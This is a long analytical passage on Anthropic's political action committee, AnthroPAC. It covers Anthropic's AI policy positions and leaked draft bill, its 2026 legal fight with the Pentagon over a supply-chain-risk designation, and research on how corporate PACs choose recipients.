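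Anthropic had helped delay that bill. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl, the company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. If that is right, Anthropic wanted less government power over models than two leading Republicans were willing to consider.

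The White House has been more reluctant. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and Amodei responded that testing should be mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The gap between them had narrowed, however. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Until then they had mostly dismissed such risks and tried to override state safety laws.

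Anthropic's allies on chips include some of the most conservative senators. Amodei's 2025 statement cites Hawley and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who agree with him that selling advanced chips to China would help the Chinese Communist Party. Democrats hold this view too. In December 2025, Chris Coons of Delaware joined the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts on a bill to restrict such sales. The main opponent has been the administration, and Amodei has criticised its handling of export restrictions as too lax.

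State laws divide the parties more. The White House has tried to block as many as it can, and Republicans who want federal rules usually want them to preempt state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put Trahan at odds with Democratic leaders in the House. Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. Yet three Democrats had signed on to the draft, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Raw Story that preemption could make sense in the long run under certain conditions. Republican state legislators who want to pass AI bills have also clashed with the White House.

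### Whether it needs both parties

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party had that many in the 2025–26 Congress. A president can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Anthropic therefore needs Republican support to get the federal law it describes, and would still need some under a Democratic majority.

Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary bill, so Democrats alone could have blocked a stand-alone ban on state AI laws. But Republicans had put the 2025 ban into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. To remove the ban, the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed at least four Republicans. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to want Republican allies in the same dispute that critics cite as evidence of its partisanship.

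The argument is weaker outside Congress. Democrats control the legislatures in California and Massachusetts and can pass AI safety laws there without Republican votes. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and was the only major AI lab to do so, according to Fortune (2025). It has since supported a Massachusetts safety bill that OpenAI opposed in part.

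A company that needs votes from both parties doesn't have to give them equal amounts of money. It can hire lobbyists, as Anthropic has, or donate to a handful of Republicans with power over AI bills and otherwise support Democrats. The need for bipartisan votes is a good reason to expect AnthroPAC to fund some Republicans, particularly committee leaders and sponsors of relevant bills, but a much weaker reason to expect an even split.

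The political lead whom Anthropic advertised for in October 2026 would also build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. The job includes briefing candidates, mapping the likely field in each party, and planning for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration. Outside experts whom Forlini consulted for Fortune saw the programme as a bid for influence. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, described it as the start of a relationship with whoever is president in 2029. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability had never seen a company formalise such work to this degree, and thought the purpose was to shape or prevent regulation. On either reading, Anthropic has a reason to court both parties, since it cannot know who will win.

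### Whether the agenda is Democratic anyway

A sceptic can reply that recruiting Republicans to a Democratic programme does not make the programme bipartisan. Sacks, who has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said it had hired liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". This criticism has some merit, since the state laws Anthropic supports come mostly from Democratic legislatures. Its economic proposals of June 2026 include wage insurance and a larger social safety net, which Democrats are more likely to favour. And when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, Senate Democrats, including Adam Schiff of California, began drafting limits on both, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

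But the reply has trouble with chips, where Anthropic sides with Cotton and Hawley against a Republican president for not being tough enough on China. It also has trouble with the Democratic left. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Anthropic's framework is milder than either. Zach Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told The Daily Signal that AI policy causes "intense intra-party disagreement on both sides". (Graves is not a neutral witness, since his organisation advises Anthropic on election safeguards.)

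Anthropic's agenda is probably closer to the typical Democrat's views than to the typical Republican's, mainly because of its stance on state laws and mandatory rules. But it is well within the range of views that Republicans in Congress hold, so Republicans could pass the company's test of candidates' views, though fewer Republicans than Democrats probably would.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI safety advocates, many of whom had regarded Anthropic as an ally, were furious.

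Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

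Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and automated AI research.

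The spokesperson's claim is true of part of the draft. In its June framework, Anthropic had listed court enforcement as one way to prevent government overreach. But it had also called for published standards for evaluators, and had accepted preemption only if federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures it proposed. A bill with self-certified evaluators and no power to set standards does not meet that condition, so Anthropic was offering Congress preemption on easier terms than the framework had set.

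Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded within days that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text and that his team had gone beyond what he intended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the document himself. His account may be true, but it is an odd one for a chief executive to give of his company's main legislative proposal.

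The draft is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic works for the Democrats. It would have given the White House much of the preemption it wanted and limited what a future Democratic administration could do to AI companies. Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom the April sceptics expected AnthroPAC to fund, criticized the draft. Hashim saw it as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That motive would lead the company to seek allies in whichever party held power, and it is less flattering than the public-spirited case Anthropic makes for bipartisanship.

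## Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

When AnthroPAC registered in April 2026, Anthropic and the Trump administration had been quarrelling in public for nearly six months. The dispute began over lobbying, spread to weapons and surveillance, and had by then reached two federal courts. Trump's allies took it as proof that Anthropic would not fund Republicans, though it also gave the company its strongest reason yet to fund them.

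### Sacks's accusations

In October 2025 Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage. He also accused it of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei responded that month with the long statement in which he praised several of Trump's policies. He denied that Claude was politically biased, said that Anthropic supported AI start-ups and, as Fortune noted, used Vice President JD Vance's words to make his case. Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest donors, also defended the company, which probably did it little good with Republicans.

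The two accusations imply different political spending. A "woke" company would be expected to fund Democrats, while a company bent on capturing its regulators would fund the party writing the regulations, which in April 2026 was the Republicans. If Sacks was right about regulatory capture, he was probably wrong to scoff "Both parties lol" six months later.

### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision, but by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Judge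 Rita Lin, who later heard the company's lawsuit in San Francisco, reconstructed the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Lin's account, the two men argued about contract language and what the model could safely do, and party politics did not come up.

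On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all of the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a risk. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

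Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", mostly in capitals, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months' grace for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. He also forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. The law it cited defines the risk as sabotage or subversion of a national security system by "an adversary", and no other American company has ever received the label, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

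Agencies complied at once. The General Services Administration, which had approved Anthropic as a vendor six months earlier, suspended the company's models the same day. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company told the court that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

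Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Claude was a "black box" and that a hostile supplier could alter it or switch it off during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted a say in operations. In a later declaration he traced this to a December meeting where the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, a condition to which a commander could reasonably object. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty the military should not have to accept.

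That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the army could not use Claude for payroll.

### Amodei's message to staff

On the evening of the break, Amodei wrote a long message to Anthropic's employees, which The Information published on 4 March. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because "we haven't donated to Trump". Sherwood News' *Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted for lack of “dictator-style praise”* reports that he also said Sam Altman had given Trump such praise while Anthropic had not. He noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. He also listed reasons unrelated to money, such as Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its refusal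 to give up its two limits.

On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the tone of the message in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained. He wrote that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was by then out of date, and he denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He also described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. Michael then announced on X that no negotiation was under way, as Fortune (2026) reported. But on the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". The leak probably helped to end those talks, although the designation had already made a deal harder.

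Amodei wrote the message within hours of the president's attack and disowned it six days later, so it should not be given too much weight. Still, it is unusual evidence, because it shows Anthropic's chief executive discussing political donations with his own staff. He evidently believed that money bought favour with this White House. A sceptic will read the passage as pride in having declined to donate, but Amodei had also identified a mistake that a company could correct cheaply.

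If he did want to correct it, a corporate PAC was the wrong way to win over Trump himself. Fortune (2026) described in June how Meta had courted him. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and the company helped pay for the new White House ballroom and recruited a former Trump adviser, Dina Powell McCormick, to help lead its AI strategy. By mid-October, AnthroPAC had raised about a sixtieth of what the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. That is too little to compete for a president's attention, but it can still be useful with members of Congress, who collect campaign money in much smaller amounts.

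### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the designation made under a procurement statute, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In Washington, it went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to challenge a parallel designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

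| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, the first designation | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocked all three | 8 April: court declined to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal against the March ruling still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still pending on 20 November |

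In the California case, Lin granted Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, which holds until the court decides the case. She wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the government's "real motive was unlawful retaliation", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and allowed it to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

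Lin delayed the injunction by seven days so that the government could seek emergency relief, but it did not seek any. The order took effect on 2 April, and AnthroPAC registered on 3 April. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a committee needs a treasurer, a bank account and some planning. When Anthropic launched its PAC, one designation was blocked and the other was still in force.

The setback came five days later. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, and weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", in a post quoted by Fox News' *US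 military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. (He also called it a stay, which is what the court had just denied to Anthropic.)

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising its views, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not change or shut down a model once it was running on the military's systems. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps.

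Unlike Lin, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model does not answer that fear, which concerns what the company might do before delivery. The D.C. Circuit also had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin had to assess a ban that covered the whole government and the private dealings of every defence contractor.

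Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, so each side can dismiss the ruling it dislikes as partisan. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, makes that harder because another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed her. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

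On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. While both lawsuits continue, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but the government may not enforce Trump's order to the other agencies or Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

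The outside briefs in the Washington case are more directly relevant to AnthroPAC than the rulings are, because they show that Anthropic had potential allies on the right even while the president was calling it a company of the radical left. Conservatives who distrust federal power had their own reasons to object to the designation. Anthropic's supporters in the case included the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and several technology trade associations, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union. Thayer wrote the only outside brief for the government listed on the docket.

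### Relations after AnthroPAC's launch

The administration started working with Anthropic again within weeks, mainly because of Mythos. The company announced the model on 7 April, after briefing senior officials on its hacking abilities. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House, in talks that Anthropic described in court papers as "productive and constructive". Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. She found this inconsistent with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

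The improvement did not last. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them nineteen days later, on 1 July. The forced withdrawal may help to explain why the company's leaked draft bill would have required Commerce to persuade a court before blocking a model.

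By autumn relations were friendlier. Amodei signed the White House accord on self-regulation on 29 September, and in October Trump said he liked him. Eight months earlier, Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences". But praise from Trump is weak evidence that the conflict is over, and the Pentagon had not backed down. The D.C. Circuit ruled in the Pentagon's favour on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing two weeks after Amodei signed the accord.

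### What the conflict predicts about AnthroPAC's giving

Critics infer that Anthropic would be unlikely to fund Republicans after a Republican president tried to cut it off from the government and its contractors, and after its chief executive wrote bitterly about him to the staff. AnthroPAC's dependence on employee donations strengthens this argument. Many employees were presumably angry, and they could decline to give if the committee supported Hegseth's defenders.

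If that is right, AnthroPAC should have given Democrats at least as large a share of its donations as Anthropic's employees did, meaning 80% or more. Democrats who sided with Anthropic, such as Adam Schiff, would be natural recipients. The few Republican recipients would be people who already agreed with the company, and they would probably have received their money after the White House softened its position.

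The conflict also supports the opposite inference, that Anthropic had a reason to fund Republicans. Anthropic had learned that officials could threaten billions of dollars of its revenue within an afternoon, and Congress was one of the few bodies that could restrain them. Congress wrote both of the laws the Pentagon used and can narrow them. The statute in the California case also requires the defense secretary to notify the relevant congressional committees of each designation, which gives their members an early chance to object. Republican objections would carry the most weight, because Republicans ran those committees and the administration could dismiss Democrats as opponents.

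If this inference is right, the Republican share would be well above the roughly one-fifth that employees' giving habits would suggest. The money would go early, to party leaders and to members of the committees that oversee defence, spending and technology. It would also go to Republicans who had sided with Trump, because Anthropic needed to persuade them. Critics would find it hard to explain a donation to one of these Republicans, whereas a donation to a Republican who already shared Anthropic's views on chips would be consistent with both the critics' account and this one.

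Anthropic's behaviour under pressure supports the second inference. It put Liddell on its board five weeks after Hegseth's contract order and two weeks before the break. It kept exchanging draft contract language with Michael after Trump denounced it, and Amodei was at the White House about three weeks after the injunction. These are the actions of a company trying to mend relations with the people in power. The dispute was also over two contract terms, and Anthropic could hold its position on both while funding Republicans.

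But a reason to seek Republican allies does not determine how much Anthropic would spend on them. A few well-chosen donations might have seemed enough, especially since the relief it won in 2026 came from a judge. With elections due in November, Anthropic also had to allow for Democrats winning control of some of those congressional committees.

It is also hard to test the two inferences against AnthroPAC's filings because candidates can turn donations down. In April 2026, a Republican who took Anthropic's money risked an opponent's advertisement quoting the president's post, so a low Republican share that spring could reflect the candidates' caution as much as the company's reluctance. That risk fell once Trump had spoken well of Amodei. A donation to a Republican before then is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's attitude than the absence of one.

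## How corporate PACs choose whom to fund

Doubters and defenders of AnthroPAC disagree about whether it would follow its employees' politics or court whoever holds power over Anthropic's business. One way to judge is to look at other companies' PACs, of which Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, counted 1,538 active in the 2012 election cycle alone. Most corporate PACs fund the people in power, although the likely exceptions have something in common with Anthropic.

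### From an employee's pay to a campaign

A company may generally ask only what the FEC calls "a limited group of people" to contribute to its PAC, mainly shareholders, managers, salaried professionals and their families. Most of Anthropic's engineers and researchers probably belong to this group. The company may also ask its other employees for contributions in writing twice a year. Foreign citizens who are not permanent residents may not contribute. Contributions must be voluntary, and Amazon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its PAC's money came only from voluntary gifts by eligible employees and shareholders. The company can pay its PAC's running costs.

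Employees can contribute up to $5,000 a year, but they do not choose the recipients. Li and DiSalvo write in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* that senior executives and government-affairs officers oversee corporate PACs. Company directors are often involved too. Bonica cites a 2014 index in which the boards of 65 percent of major corporations regularly reviewed political spending, though only 15 percent of the corporations required the board to approve all of it. Anthropic's arrangement, in which political staff make recommendations to a PAC board and the company's leaders, is therefore fairly ordinary.

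An employee who dislikes a corporate PAC's choices can complain or stop contributing. Stopping contributions is the main way employees' politics can influence the PAC, and how much influence this gives them varies a lot between companies.

The committee must report its gifts to candidates, along with the name and employer of anyone who contributes more than $200 in a year. ProPublica's *Google Llc Netpac* shows that Google's PAC filed its September 2024 accounts on 18 October and those for the first half of October on the 24th, before the general election. Employees can therefore find out within weeks where their money went.

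### The lower limit for a new committee

A PAC may give $5,000 to a candidate for each election only after it has qualified as a "multicandidate" committee. Until then, its limit is the same as an individual's. The FEC's *Limits on contributions made to candidates by the SSF* gives these amounts for 2025–26 (an SSF is a corporate PAC):

| Donor | To a candidate, per election | To another PAC, per year | To a national party committee, per year |
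|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $3,500 | $5,000 | $44,300 |
| New PAC | $3,500 | $5,000 | $44,300 |
| Multicandidate PAC | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

Contribution limits apply separately to the primary and the general election, so a new PAC can give $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both, and a multicandidate PAC can give $10,000. A candidate who loses the primary does not get a separate limit for the general election. Multicandidate status raises the limit for candidates but cuts the amount a PAC may give a national party committee by about two thirds.

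A corporate PAC can give a politician more by contributing to their leadership PAC, up to $5,000 a year on top of its gifts to their campaign. Without multicandidate status, AnthroPAC could have given a member of Congress $12,000 in 2026, with $7,000 going to the campaign and $5,000 to the leadership PAC.

To qualify for the higher limit, a corporate PAC must have been registered for six months, received contributions from more than 50 people and given any amount to each of at least five federal candidates, according to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*. The law firm Wiley noted in *Starting a New PAC?* (2013) that the FEC had confirmed there were no shortcuts. AnthroPAC registered on 3 April, so the earliest it could qualify was 3 October, a month before the election. By then most primaries were over, and qualifying would have let it give a candidate $1,500 more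 for the general election.

AnthroPAC could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, as could an employee giving directly, so the Washington Examiner's figure of $5,000 per candidate matched neither limit. A reader relying on that figure might have taken a $3,500 cheque from AnthroPAC that spring as lukewarm support, when it was the maximum for one election.

### What the money is for

Political scientists describe most corporate PAC giving as access-seeking, meaning that it is meant to get a hearing from powerful lawmakers in either party. Corporate PACs give mostly to incumbents who are likely to keep their seats, whereas a donor who wanted to change who sits in Congress would concentrate on close races.

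Corporate PACs gave federal candidates $152.6 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 2* (2025). Incumbents received 94 percent of the money, challengers 2 percent, and candidates for open seats the rest. Republicans received $85.2 million, or 56 percent, and Democrats $66.5 million, or 44 percent.

Republicans held a narrow majority in the House during that cycle, with about 51 percent of the seats, and received 58 percent of what corporate PACs gave to House candidates. In the Senate, where Democrats had the majority, the table shows Democrats receiving more, $8.3 million to $5.0 million, which would fit access-seeking. The Senate figures look doubtful, though, because the table lists exactly the same amount, $1,472,211, for gifts to Republican senators from corporate PACs and from the PACs of membership organisations. This is probably a copying error. The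 House accounts for nine tenths of the money, so correcting the Senate figures would change the overall split between the parties very little.

Changes over time are better evidence, because a company's employees do not switch parties whenever Congress does. Bonica found that corporate PACs gave Republicans 65 percent of their money in the 2006 cycle, when the party controlled both chambers. Democrats then won both, and the PACs split their money about evenly in each of the next two cycles. Directors and chief executives of the 500 largest American companies instead shifted toward Republicans after the party lost Congress, giving it 48 percent of their personal donations in 2006 and 61 percent in 2008.

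Google's PAC, for example, gave $5,000 each to the campaigns of three House Republicans on 7 March 2025, twenty months before the next general election, according to a disclosure by Google. They were Brett Guthrie, the new chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee; Darrell Issa, who led a judiciary subcommittee responsible for AI and intellectual property; and Lisa McClain, a member of the party's House leadership. On the same day, the PAC gave another $5,000 each to Guthrie's and McClain's leadership PACs. All three members had power over bills that mattered to Google.

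These sums are small compared with what companies spend on lobbying. Bonica estimates that companies spent at least $5.18 billion on federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010, compared with $246 million on federal campaigns. Amazon spent $17.87 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Bonica calls PAC contributions "very expensive, very targeted advertising buys" in support of a company's lobbyists. If AnthroPAC followed this model, its donations would be most useful to the people lobbying for Anthropic's AI bill, who would want the money to go to members with influence over the bill.

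### Democratic staff, bipartisan committees

The doubters assumed that Anthropic's PAC would donate the way its employees did. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are a good test of that assumption because their employees also favour Democrats by a wide margin.

Reuters reported in September 2024, in an article carried by ThePrint, that employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and their families had given Kamala Harris's campaign $2.16 million, nearly 40 times what they gave Donald Trump's. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* found that donations from Amazon and Microsoft workers also favoured Harris. Both reports used data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025), about 80 percent of donations from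 the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, and the ratio was similar at Google and Microsoft.

Here is how those donations compare with the companies' committees in the 2024 cycle:

| Company | PAC receipts | PAC spending | PAC's recipients | Employees' own donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $967,882 | $737,500 | Both parties, mainly incumbents | Nearly 40 to 1 for Harris over Trump |
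| Microsoft | $1,035,270 | $1,165,115 | Both parties | About 80% to Democrats |
| Amazon | No separate figure | No separate figure | Two thirds Republican, but only if combined with the Bezos family's PACs | More to Harris than to Trump |
| All corporate PACs | – | $152.6 million (to candidates) | 56% Republican, 44% Democratic | – |

The amounts for Microsoft come from ProPublica's *Microsoft Corporation Stakeholders Voluntary Pac Msvpac*. Microsoft's undated list of recipients includes $15,000 each for the Democrats' House and Senate campaign committees, and money for the Colorado Republican Committee and a leadership PAC whose name refers to electing "effective Republicans".

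The Amazon figure is weak evidence that the company's own PAC favoured Republicans. United for Respect's *An analysis of Amazon and Bezos activity in the current political cycle* puts the Republican share at more than two thirds of total spending, but it counts Amazon's PAC together with committees linked to the family of the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. Those committees spent heavily on independent campaigning, which a corporate PAC seldom does. United for Respect also campaigns against Amazon's labour practices.

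The employee figures also cover donations to Harris and Trump, who were running for president, a race in which most corporate PACs take little part. Trump may have put off Republican engineers who would have supported a Republican senator. A comparison of gifts to congressional candidates would be fairer. But Zhao Li, a political scientist then at Princeton, had looked at about three decades of donations by Google employees. She said on the Facts About PACs Podcast's *Internal Dynamics of Business PAC Fundraising* (2021) that about nine in ten of the employees who donated had only ever supported Democrats. Google's PAC nonetheless "looks just like any business PAC", giving to incumbents and members of relevant committees in both parties.

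Donors at Google were probably at least as Democratic as those at Anthropic, who gave 82 percent of their dollars to Democrats. Google's PAC still funded both parties, so the political leanings of Anthropic's staff do not show that AnthroPAC cannot do the same.

Companies also have a commercial reason to fund both parties. Michael Beckel of the campaign finance group Issue One told Reuters that many businesses have customers in both parties and do not want to offend half of them. That applies to Anthropic, which sells Claude to companies and agencies run by people of all political views.

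### How well employees' politics predict a PAC

Bonica directly tested how people and committees differ in choosing candidates. For every donor with at least 25 federal contributions between 2004 and 2012, he compared two explanations of the donor's choices. One used only how close the candidate's politics were to the donor's. The other used signs of the candidate's power, such as being an incumbent, belonging to the majority party or being likely to win.

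Among 1,193 corporate PACs, power explained the choices better for 680 and politics for 111, with no clear difference for the remaining 402. Among directors and chief executives, politics was the better explanation for 397 and power for only 27. In a random sample of 5,000 other individual donors, politics was the better explanation for 4,223 and power for 90. People who run large companies mostly donate according to their political opinions, even while their companies' PACs donate for business reasons.

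This is another reason not to use the 99 percent figure as a forecast, since nearly all of that money came from individuals. Still, the Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity Primer* (2026) notes that people often see a prominent executive's or director's donations as reflecting the company, while employees' donations may or may not match its official giving.

Bonica's contrast is slightly overstated, because some executives also gave personally to gain access. *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, which covers 401,557 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018, finds that their donations to a politician rose by 11 percent when the politician joined a committee relevant to their company. This access-seeking giving totaled an estimated $20 million over the whole period, a modest sum for so many people.

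Jan Stuckatz's *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2021) compares employees' donations with those of their company's PAC at 12,737 public companies between 2003 and 2018. It finds that only 16.7 percent of employees' donations went to candidates the PAC also supported, partly because employees give to presidential candidates and to challengers whom a PAC would avoid. Stuckatz also followed pairs of companies and legislators over time and found that employees gave more to politicians their company supported. Employees may therefore sometimes follow the PAC, whereas the doubters had in mind a PAC that follows its employees.

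Another of Stuckatz's studies gives the doubters better support. It uses almost 1.7 million contribution records from 2003 to 2016, and, according to PoliSciData's *Political Alignment between Firms and Employees in the United States*, employees' donations correlate strongly with their employer's party leanings. Google's experience can still be consistent with this finding, because a correlation describes how companies rank against one another, not how closely each PAC matches its own employees. Suppose that employees give Republicans 10 percent of their donations at a software company and 70 percent at an oil company, while the companies' PACs give Republicans 50 and 80 percent. The correlation is perfect, yet the software company's PAC gives Republicans five times the share that its employees do.

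If a company's employees donate mostly to Democrats, its PAC will probably give Democrats a somewhat larger share of its money than the average corporate PAC does, but that share is unlikely to match the employees' own.

### Employees who stop giving

Contributions are voluntary, so a PAC that annoys its donors may have less to spend. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, tested this with donation records and an experiment.

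The records covered the election cycles from 1990 to 2016. Li compared Republican and Democratic donors to the same committee as it shifted its money between the parties. This controlled for how generous each donor usually was and for anything that affected all of a committee's donors in a given cycle, such as a merger or a better fundraiser. Donors became less likely to give when more of the committee's money went to the party they opposed.

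The effect was moderate. *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* estimates in its appendix that about 15 percent of the potential donors gave enough to be listed by name in an average cycle. Among people who had only ever supported one party, it estimates that a PAC's switch from funding only Democrats to funding only Republicans would change the gap between Republican and Democratic donors' giving rates by about 8 percentage points.

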